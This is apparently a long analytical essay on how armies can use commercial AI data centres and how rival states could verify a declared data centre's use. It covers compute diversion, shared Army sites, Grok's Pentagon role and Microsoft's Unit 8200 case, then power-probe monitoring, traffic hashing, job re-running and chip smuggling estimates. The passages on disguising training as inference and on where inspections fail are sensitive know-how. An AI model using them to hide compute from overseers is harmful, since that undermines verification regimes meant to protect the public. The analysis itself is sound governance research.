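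El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's supercomputer for American nuclear weapons work, has sustained about 1.8 × 10^18 64-bit operations a second. Five thousand Nvidia H100 chips have a peak of about a fifth of that, and 5,000 of the newer B300s have less than half a per cent. This decline in 64-bit performance may not continue, since Nvidia has specified about 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second for each Rubin chip, the B300's successor. Software can also emulate 64-bit matrix multiplication on low-precision hardware, but this helps less with simulations that spend most of their time on other operations or on moving data.

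These chips could still be useful for weapons design, despite being a poor fit. ASCI White, which Livermore used for nuclear weapons simulations from 2000, had a peak of about 12 trillion operations a second. Ten B300s have a higher rated peak. The first nuclear weapons were built before modern computers existed. A state without test data or proven simulation software would probably gain little from more chips.

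Other military simulations are less demanding. Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests for computing and storage to support ocean monitoring, which can help predict how sonar will perform. Engineers can also train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation and then run the network at low precision, but they first need reliable simulation results or measurements to train it on.

### Diverting 5 per cent of a cluster

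Suppose that someone takes 5 per cent of a cluster of 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, and the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The total is

5,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The job uses 5,000 × 24 × 90 = 10.8 million chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, within the range that cloud companies charged in 2025 and early 2026, the diverted time would be worth $27 million. Rental prices vary with the provider and the length of the contract, and each 50-cent change in the hourly price would change that value by $5.4 million.

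Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The diverted computing would supply almost three-quarters of that. But Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 30 times the diverted amount. At the same rate of diversion, an army would need about eight years to match the computing used for Grok 4.

Total FLOP is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding more efficient training methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of DeepSeek-V3, a much more capable model than the original GPT-4. It used H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for China, which has slower links. The diversion would supply nearly four times as many chip-hours. A team as skilled as DeepSeek's could therefore train a strong model on the diverted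 chips, though not one that rivalled the largest commercial models of 2026.

#### Visibility

The site would look almost the same from outside. At about one kilowatt per chip, the 5,000 H100s would draw five of the cluster's 100 megawatts, similar to what they would draw on civilian work. The military would not need a new building or more cooling. The best evidence would be inside, in job records, bills and what staff know, so outsiders would need some way to monitor what the chips were doing.

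The owner would be harder to deceive than a rival state. Without the diverted chips, a civilian training run planned for 90 days on the whole cluster would take almost 95. Managers could mistake that delay for the effect of ordinary interruptions. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and it counted more than 90 per cent effective training time as a success. But an engineer who checked the records would find that 5,000 working chips were not being used for the civilian job.

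#### Delay

Operators can load a different program onto a chip in minutes or hours. Preparing the software, the data and the staff, who may need security clearances, takes longer. If all of these are ready, conversion could take less than a day, compared with almost a year for the carrier *Ryūhō*.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much slower the software can be. Anthropic's models were the first the Pentagon put on its classified networks. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred the company from federal contracts after it refused to loosen restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Anthropic's models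 from critical systems. Replacing a model that people already depend on is harder than starting a new project, but the difficulty was not a lack of chips.

#### Cost

The main cost of using a commercial cluster for military work is the civilian work it displaces. If the cluster is full, the rental price roughly measures that cost. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the owner loses little beyond electricity. Secrecy adds the expense of cleared staff and separate storage. The owner may also lose customers if the arrangement becomes public, or its buildings if an enemy learns of it. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said Iran had targeted Amazon's data centre in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

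### Open sharing on American army bases

The US Army plans to share data centres openly with commercial customers. In March 2026 it announced that it had chosen two companies for exclusive negotiations (*Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data centre company, on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army expected the Fort Bliss site to begin operating in the 2027 fiscal year and the Dugway site in 2029.

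The companies would pay for the buildings and run them. An Army spokesperson told Truthout that the leases would last 50 years and that the Army would receive dedicated computing as rent (*Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*). The companies could sell the spare capacity commercially.

The first stage at Fort Bliss would supply about 100 megawatts for computing, according to WTOP News' *Proposed Fort Bliss data center could use more power than all of El Paso* (2026). At one kilowatt per chip, that much power could run about 100,000 H100s, the same number as in the diversion example. The Army expects the complex to need 3 gigawatts by 2029, more than El Paso's electricity company can currently generate.

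Under this arrangement, the Army avoids the initial cost of construction but gives up cash rent for land it owns. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Truthout that he feared a large public subsidy if the companies got the land too cheaply. The Army has not published the share of computing it will receive. A rival would therefore know that the site had a military role without knowing how many chips served the Army, and could easily miss an increase in that number.

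The March agreements were conditional, and the Army and the companies still had to settle the leases. On 19 November 2026 the Army invited bids for nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. Bids are due by 18 January 2027. This time each bid must include a power plant and may also include a data centre. National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* reports that the Army's first preference for any data centre is a secure facility that can handle classified work. But the Army does not promise to buy any of the computing, so the developers must find their own customers.

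Companies can also benefit from building data centres on Army bases. National Law Review suggests that developers on military land may face fewer local restrictions at a time of growing opposition to data centres. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) cites an August poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centres in their area.

The plans also have critics in Congress. According to Mother Jones, Republicans rejected an amendment to ban AI data centres on federal land. The House Armed Services Committee did approve a ban on Chinese-built components in data centres on military bases, in its draft defence bill for 2027. The Army objected that this would drive away commercial partners and more than $1.3 billion in private investment. A shared site uses the civilian supply chain, so the Army must accept its security risks or pay more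 to avoid them.

### xAI and the Pentagon

A lawsuit over air pollution produced some of the most specific public information about military use of commercial AI. In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP says xAI needed air-quality permits for the turbines and had none.

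The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and submitted Stanley's statement in support. According to Terrill, Stanley wrote that xAI's model Grok had helped American forces deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. He also described Grok as one of only four models supporting critical operations on the Pentagon's Secret and Top-Secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines in NAACP lawsuit*.

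Stanley had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance, and he did not explain how operators used it in the attacks. His statement is therefore evidence that the Pentagon uses Grok in targeting, but not that Grok chose the 2,000 targets. The two billion tokens a day cover all use of Maven on the top-secret network, so Grok's share may be much smaller.

Stanley argued for protecting the turbines mainly because of training. He warned that without the power plant, xAI would have less capacity to develop future versions of Grok, including the government version. If one training run produces the basis for both the commercial and the military model, the whole cluster serves both purposes and, unlike in the diversion example, there is no diverted share for an inspector to find.

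Judge Debra Brown refused the Justice Department's request on 19 October. She let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end the lawsuit on its own, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI Data Centre*. Truthout reports that she did not consider the government's national security concerns relevant. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the court had also not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction.

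The government revealed the military work to protect the site. If neighbours sued over noise or pollution, a state with a covert programme in a civilian data centre might likewise have to choose between revealing the programme and letting the site close.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

In August 2025 the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language news site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud since 2022. The journalists used leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to help identify bombing targets in Gaza.

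Microsoft knew that Unit 8200 was a customer. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in late 2021, and Microsoft engineers helped build a separate, secure area for the unit in the cloud. But the company said it had not known what kind of data the unit would store there. After an earlier review, it had reported in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people in Gaza.

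After the August reports, Microsoft brought in an outside law firm and examined its own business records, including emails and accounts. It said it did not look at the customer's files. On 25 September it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity.

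By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings elsewhere. The Guardian reported that as much as 8,000 terabytes had left a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first story. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second could move that much in about a week. The unit therefore probably kept most of its data when it lost the supplier.

This case shows that a cloud company can know its customer, and even help to build the system, without establishing what the customer uses it for. The arrangement lasted about three years before people with inside knowledge exposed it. Microsoft then had a reason to check its records, which confirmed part of the story. The case involved storing and analysing data, so it does not show that an army could secretly train a large model in a commercial cluster.

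### What Chinese procurement records show

Purchases by the Chinese armed forces are some evidence of military demand for commercial AI. Reuters reported in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies, research institutes and universities had bought small batches of Nvidia chips that the United States had barred from export to China. Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with military links, bought six A100s, the generation before the H100, to train a model. Six chips are enough to adapt a modest model but far too few to train a large one from scratch.

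Requests are weaker evidence than purchases. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Some were for Nvidia or AMD chips, and others were for systems using DeepSeek's models. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and the researchers take this as a sign that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes. The requests do not show whether the PLA received working systems or adopted them.

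The PLA published the requests partly to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry. It had to tell these civilian suppliers what it wanted, and foreign researchers could read the same documents. The requests have since disappeared from the internet. The data set never included classified requests, so a secret programme would be unlikely to appear in it.

The purchases and requests do not show the PLA taking over part of a commercial training cluster. Its ability to do so is inferred from the hardware and from China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The researchers also conclude that looser American export controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop military AI. The PLA's requests for American chips support this conclusion fairly directly, but they do not show how large the effect would be.

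### How much computing military AI needs

The small Chinese budgets support an argument that diverting training clusters matters less than it seems. On the estimates above, one server could adapt a model in less than two days, and a few hundred chips could handle Maven's reported use on the top-secret network. A drone that recognises vehicles can run its model on a small onboard chip. An army can also download models published by companies such as DeepSeek and avoid the cost of the original training. If most military uses are like these, a state could keep every large cluster on civilian work and still have a great deal of military AI.

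The argument is strongest for established tasks such as sorting images or summarising reports. It is weaker for cyber operations, where a slightly better model may find a weakness that others miss and thousands of copies could search at once. It also assumes that armies can get good models from someone else. Companies can refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions, and they usually keep their best models to themselves. A government that wanted a model of that quality without a supplier's conditions would have to steal one or train its own.

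Such a government would need the training cluster only once, for 90 days. It could then copy the finished model to an army site and run it there on a few hundred chips, while the cluster returned to civilian work. A rival that discovered the diversion a month later could no longer stop the training, and destroying the cluster would leave the army's copy intact.

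## Checking what a declared AI data centre is used for

Inspectors who visited a data centre during the 90-day diversion could count all 100,000 chips in place, even though 5,000 of them were training a model for an army.

The owner of a declared data centre might make three claims that a rival would want to check: how much computing the chips did, what kind of work it was (such as training a model, running a finished one or simulating the weather), and that the work had a civilian purpose.

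In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the inspection of a known data centre into steps. Inspectors have to confirm that the operator described the declared jobs truthfully, that those jobs obeyed the rules, and that they account for all the chips' time. A state that wanted to cheat would do so at the step where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching a false description but only a 20 per cent chance of noticing unaccounted-for chip time, their chance of catching a careful cheat would be about 20 per cent.

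### Why purpose is the hardest claim to check

The amount of computing depends on physical quantities: the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The kind of work also leaves physical traces, because training involves steps that running a model does not. But two jobs with different purposes can involve the same arithmetic. A model that finds lorries in satellite images works the same way whether the lorries are at a port or a barracks.

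Training data can sometimes reveal a model's purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could limit specialised military models by restricting the use of weapons data, but they note that their methods do not cover small models, which may often be enough for narrow tasks. This approach would not work well for general models. xAI could have trained Grok without any military data, and the Pentagon could still have used it for targeting.

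In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafts a design for checking data centres under an agreement between rival states. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch. Software can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether the model's answers are evidence of a forbidden use requires judgement. The two governments would also first have to agree on what is forbidden, and they might disagree, for example, about whether translating soldiers' medical records is military work.

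Language models could do some of this judging. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to summarise how customers use its models, and Clio can also detect coordinated misuse. Anthropic does not let Clio's findings trigger automatic penalties, which suggests that the company does not trust them without human review. An international inspectorate would have more reason for caution, because a mistake could end a treaty.

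### Inspections and chip-hour accounts

Inspectors could start with existing technology, by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to show whether anyone removes them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could begin this immediately if they granted inspectors access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

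Counting the chips gives an upper limit on the computing a site can do. To learn how much of that capacity went to declared work, inspectors could compare the site's total chip-hours with the operator's record of jobs:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of confirmed jobs

Over 90 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours. The diversion would use 5 per cent of that time, but the main training of DeepSeek-V3 would have taken only about 1.3 per cent. To rule out a hidden run of that size, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 per cent of the cluster's time. Plutonium accounting at very large plants has a similar weakness.

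People who work at a data centre can provide evidence about its use that counting chips cannot. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. These methods need little preparation, and they are the only ones that can directly reveal what a customer said it wanted the computing for. Insiders exposed Unit 8200's use of Microsoft's cloud, but only after about three years. The methods' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and inspectors cannot measure either in advance.

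### Measuring a chip's power

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, using a current probe clamped around its power cable. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained and ran 17 language models and during 25 other activities, including idling. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

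The method works because training produces a distinctive pattern of power use. In each training step, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each internal number should change, and then updates those numbers. Inference needs only the forward run. The update consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

Chips already report their own power use, but the operator's software reads those reports and could falsify them. Inspectors can instead measure the current directly with their own probe, but they need physical access to the chip and probably a permanent presence at the site.

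Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98 per cent. The disguises cut training speed by between 28 and 69 per cent. If large runs slowed by the same amount, a 90-day run would take between 125 and 293 days, so even a disguise that worked would give inspectors more time to find other evidence.

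A weakness of this approach is that the software has to learn what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used another H200 to test a monitor that learned only the power patterns of the declared work and raised an alarm when the current departed from them. In the main test, the declared work was inference and idle time, with 188 short episodes of training hidden among it. The monitor detected all 188, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

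The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings it learns from. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during almost all of the chip's idle time, so an inspector would have known that something was wrong. Other gaps or corrupted recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors can catch some of these failures by running a known training job and checking that the monitor reacts.

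False alarms would be a much bigger problem in a full data centre. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would involve thousands of chips at once. But no published test has shown how well this works across a cluster.

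Both experiments also relied on differences between training and other work. Many of the largest clusters exist to train models, so a probe that detected training there would only confirm the operator's declaration. Inspectors would have to tell the declared training run from a different one, which is harder. Power probes are therefore most useful at sites whose owners say they only run finished models.

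### Limiting and recording network traffic

Inspectors could also make some kinds of work impractical. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange their results, while a chatbot only needs to send out small amounts of text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer customers' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

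Limiting the connections between groups of chips would require only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not have to see the operator's code, but they would have to find every cable and watch for new ones. The limits would not stop military inference, because two such groups contain 256 chips, enough for the estimated average load of Maven on the Pentagon's top-secret network.

A more ambitious approach is to keep a record of everything that enters and leaves the building. The record can stay confidential if inspectors receive only hashes of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash. Handing over the hash therefore commits the operator to one version of the data without revealing it.

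*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes the traffic on a data centre's external links and sends the hashes to inspectors. Simple glass splitters in the fibre let the operator see everything the device sends and confirm that it sends only hashes. If inspectors later ask about a particular hash, the operator must produce data that match it.

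The device is meant to make it hard to get the results of a secret job out of the building unnoticed, though it could not stop the job from running. This matters if an army wants to move a secretly trained model to its own site. A finished model with 70 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 140 gigabytes, which the operator would have to explain if the device recorded all outgoing traffic. The record would not help if someone carried the model out on a disk or if the building had another connection, so the design relies on guards and physical searches.

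The device so far exists only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. The researchers argue that specialised hardware could reach that speed, because existing network equipment performs some of the same functions that fast. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

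### Features built into chips

A data centre's chips could log every job they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only if its basic software has been approved, and that software could keep the log. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties put encrypted data into a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program without showing either party the other's data, and signs the result. An inspector could use this to test a company's model without being able to copy it or showing the company the test questions.

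These features could reveal more about a chip's work than any outside sensor, and some are already on the market. Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chipmaker Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

A rival state has less reason than a commercial customer to trust these chips. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions. A state would also have to believe that the chip's designer and manufacturer had not secretly helped their own government. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for checking nuclear warheads, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI accelerators are far more complex, with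 tens of billions of transistors or more.

Attaching a separate security processor in a tamper-proof case could avoid the need to replace existing chips. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in use. Both sides would still have to trust the added processor, but it could be much simpler than an AI accelerator and so easier to examine.

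### Re-running a sample of jobs

A hash lets inspectors detect later changes to the operator's record of a computation, but the original record may be false. Inspectors can test it by rerunning the computation and comparing the results.

In Cankaya's full design, the operator keeps the original data and a list of the jobs they belong to. Inspectors choose hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a sealed auditing room inside the data centre, so the data never leave the building. In that room, at least three separate sets of computers re-run the job. The operator trusts one set, the inspectors trust another and a third party trusts a third, so there is no computer that everyone has to trust. If all the sets agree, the room releases a very short answer, such as a confirmation that the job matched its description.

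Inspectors need to re-run surprisingly few jobs. If a share *p* of the recorded jobs has false descriptions, and inspectors check *n* jobs at random, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of jobs are falsely described, inspectors who check 300 jobs at random have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one of them. If only one job in 1,000 is false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. These figures are the same whether the data centre runs one million jobs or 100 million.

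The calculation assumes that the record is complete and that re-running a job always exposes a false description. If re-running exposes only half of false descriptions, the chance that 300 checks catch at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If the operator has left all the military jobs out of the record, the chance is zero. Re-running therefore depends on chip-hour accounts or network records to show that no jobs are missing from the record.

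Inspectors also have to choose whether to sample whole jobs or equal blocks of chip-hours. Suppose the record lists 100,000 jobs, and one of them is a military training run that used 5 per cent of the computing. If inspectors chose 300 jobs at random, they would have a 0.3 per cent chance of picking the military run. If they instead divided the record into equal blocks of chip-hours and re-ran 60 chosen at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of checking part of it.

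Honestly declared jobs can also fail the test. AI chips round their results at every step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If this or some other fault made one honestly declared job in 1,000 fail to match, an audit of 300 such jobs would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Cankaya has shown for a small language model that software can reproduce the original rounding exactly if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Rival governments would still need to agree on how to decide whether a mismatch came from a technical fault or a false declaration. Cankaya warns that a treaty would soon collapse if one side treated every technical error as cheating.

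Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its input data, might eventually replace the auditing room. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one chip would need about 67 hours for 300 proofs. A large company could spare that much computing time, but the leading models are much bigger, and current methods cannot exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

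Even a perfect match does not show what the work was for. If an operator truthfully records that a customer trained a model on satellite images, the job will pass when inspectors re-run it, whoever the customer is. Re-running gives inspectors data they can trust, but they still have to judge the work's purpose.

### How ready the methods are

The table compares what each method can establish with what inspectors would have to rely on.

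| Method | What it can show | What inspectors must rely on | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a site has | Regular access | Usable now |
| Staff interviews and whistleblowers | Any kind of violation, including a hidden purpose | People who know and are willing to talk | Usable now, with uncertain results |
| Power probes | Whether a chip is training a model | Secure probes and sound reference recordings | Tested on single chips |
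| Network limits | That groups of chips cannot train a large model together | Knowledge of every connection | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Chip features | Which software and models ran | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but probably too weak against a state |
| Hashed traffic records | That the operator has not changed its data later | Physical security around the whole site | Simulated in software |
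| Re-running jobs | That a job happened as described | A complete record and a secure auditing room | Exact matching shown for a small model; the room is only a design |

Three broad assessments appeared before the hardware tests. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the great majority of methods needed years of research, but that states could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. In 2025 Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within a few years with serious effort. For AI inside weapons, they expected only limited verification even after five years of work. Baker and colleagues, also in 2025, found plausible answers to every technical problem they identified, but warned that a determined state could probably get around the chip,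 network and power methods until researchers had built and tested them properly.

The three teams agree closely but did not work independently. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Harack report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both 2025 studies. Their forecasts also depend on governments and companies paying for the work.

The 2026 experiments modestly increase confidence. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would be hard to identify a chip's work from its power use if the operator was trying to deceive inspectors, but possible if inspectors could first record the permitted work. Kimpson's results support this for one chip and a model of 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest commercial models. No one has yet combined the probes, network records and auditing room in a working data centre.

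Size also limits what these methods can do for arms control. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This would cover training a large military model, but much of the military AI described earlier needs a few hundred chips at most. An agreement based on these methods could restrict how armies train their most capable models but leave most everyday military uses of AI unchecked.

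### When commercial and classified work share a building

Inspectors who check a company's computing may also learn military secrets if the armed forces use the same site. Shared use worsens the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. The inspectors would most want to examine the section that handles classified work, where the state would be least willing to admit them.

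Hashes and sealed auditing rooms could protect much of the data. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, is a precedent from arms control. It analyses radiation measurements from a warhead but shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed, much as the OPCW's blinded instruments reveal only banned chemicals. But inspectors at an AI data centre would also have to examine cables, doors and equipment in person. From this they might learn how much computing the armed forces had, who worked there and how to damage the building.

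Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. If a data centre held only commercial work, inspectors could move around it without seeing anything classified. A refusal to let them in would also be stronger evidence of a violation than Iraq's refusals were, because the government could no longer cite military secrets, though the owner could still cite trade secrets.

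Under the US Army's plans for shared data centres, an inspector who wanted to check the commercial chips at Fort Bliss would have to enter an army base. Separate commercial and military sites would avoid this, but the Army would then lose the computing it hopes to receive as rent.

Putting military and commercial computing in separate data centres would not separate models that serve both kinds of customer. xAI could train Grok at an inspected commercial site and send a copy to a closed military one. An agreement would have to state whether that training run was allowed, and inspectors could not determine this from the location of the chips.

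Governments would also have to decide how to treat separate military data centres. If an agreement exempted them, an army could train its models there and would not need to hide the work in a commercial cluster. The agreement could instead limit how many chips each military site held. Inspectors would then have to count the chips, which would reveal far less than examining the jobs running on them.

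## Finding undeclared AI data centres

Inspectors can probe chips and re-run jobs only at sites they know about. A state could take chips from its declared data centres, or divert new ones before they arrive, and run them at a secret site. A rival might notice the missing chips or find the building.

### Following chips from the factory

AI chips are easiest to count when they are new. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories, inspectors could record each chip as it left production and follow it to a declared data centre. They think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they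 would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began.

Inspectors could then estimate how many chips are unaccounted for by subtracting those at declared sites and those confirmed scrapped from the number made, as UNSCOM did for Iraq's growth media. They can count chips exactly, whereas they can only estimate the plutonium left in a pipe, but the records of chips already sold are incomplete. If records were missing for one per cent of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, about 200,000 chips would be unaccounted for, enough for two clusters of 100,000.

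A balance of this kind exists for one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 does not show where the other chips went, and Epoch AI's calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China.

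### Why untraced chips are not necessarily hidden

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. It traced only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total, to specific buildings.

Neither gap shows that the remaining chips are in secret sites. Epoch AI looked only for very large data centres that it could confirm from public sources, so it did not look for most of the buildings. It attributed about 1.1 million of the untraced chips to China without naming a company, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. A chip in a university basement can be missing from a public database even though the university and its supplier know where it is.

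Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if known owners have not moved their chips to a secret site. A government working with a large cloud company could divert chips known to belong to that company, so the figure is a better guide to what an unknown buyer could hide than to what a government could.

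### Smuggling and shipment tracking

American export controls are the best evidence of how well a government can track chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had nonetheless brought in chips with the computing power of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

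Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling raised the estimate to about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

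The two results agree fairly well, but they share some cases, and both depend on guesses about what outsiders missed. Epoch AI assumed that outsiders had detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, but thought anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. Before any other adjustment, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 3 million at 10 per cent and 375,000 at 80 per cent.

In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse several employees at the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that was redirecting them to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived, in April and May 2025. As Epoch AI points out, catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deliveries, so detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it. But by the time investigators reconstruct the deliveries, the chips may have been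 running for months.

Public records reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, around half a per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

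American authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of servers made by Dell and Super Micro. *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Nusca, 2025), which summarises a Reuters report, states that they tracked only selected shipments already under investigation. Trackers used in this way can confirm a suspicion but are unlikely to reveal an unknown smuggling route. The trackers were usually in the packaging, so they could not show where the chips were after installation.

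Smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret data centres. Selling them is legal in China, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in 2024. The smugglers had to deceive American officials and suppliers, but not the Chinese government. Under an agreement between the two countries, the Chinese government could declare the smuggled chips or hide them.

Tracking chip shipments is little help if an army rents computing power instead of buying chips. WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, reports that a logistics branch of the Chinese armed forces awarded the commercial provider Paratera a contract worth about $2.8 million for GPU time. The military can send its jobs to chips in a civilian data centre, so there is no shipment to follow.

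### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* checks company announcements against satellite images. One of its two cases is a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier showed unfinished foundations. What looked like the steel frame was still nearing completion in August.

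Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its timetable was also too optimistic. It originally promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later said an initial phase would finish in December 2026. The later date was more realistic, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation.

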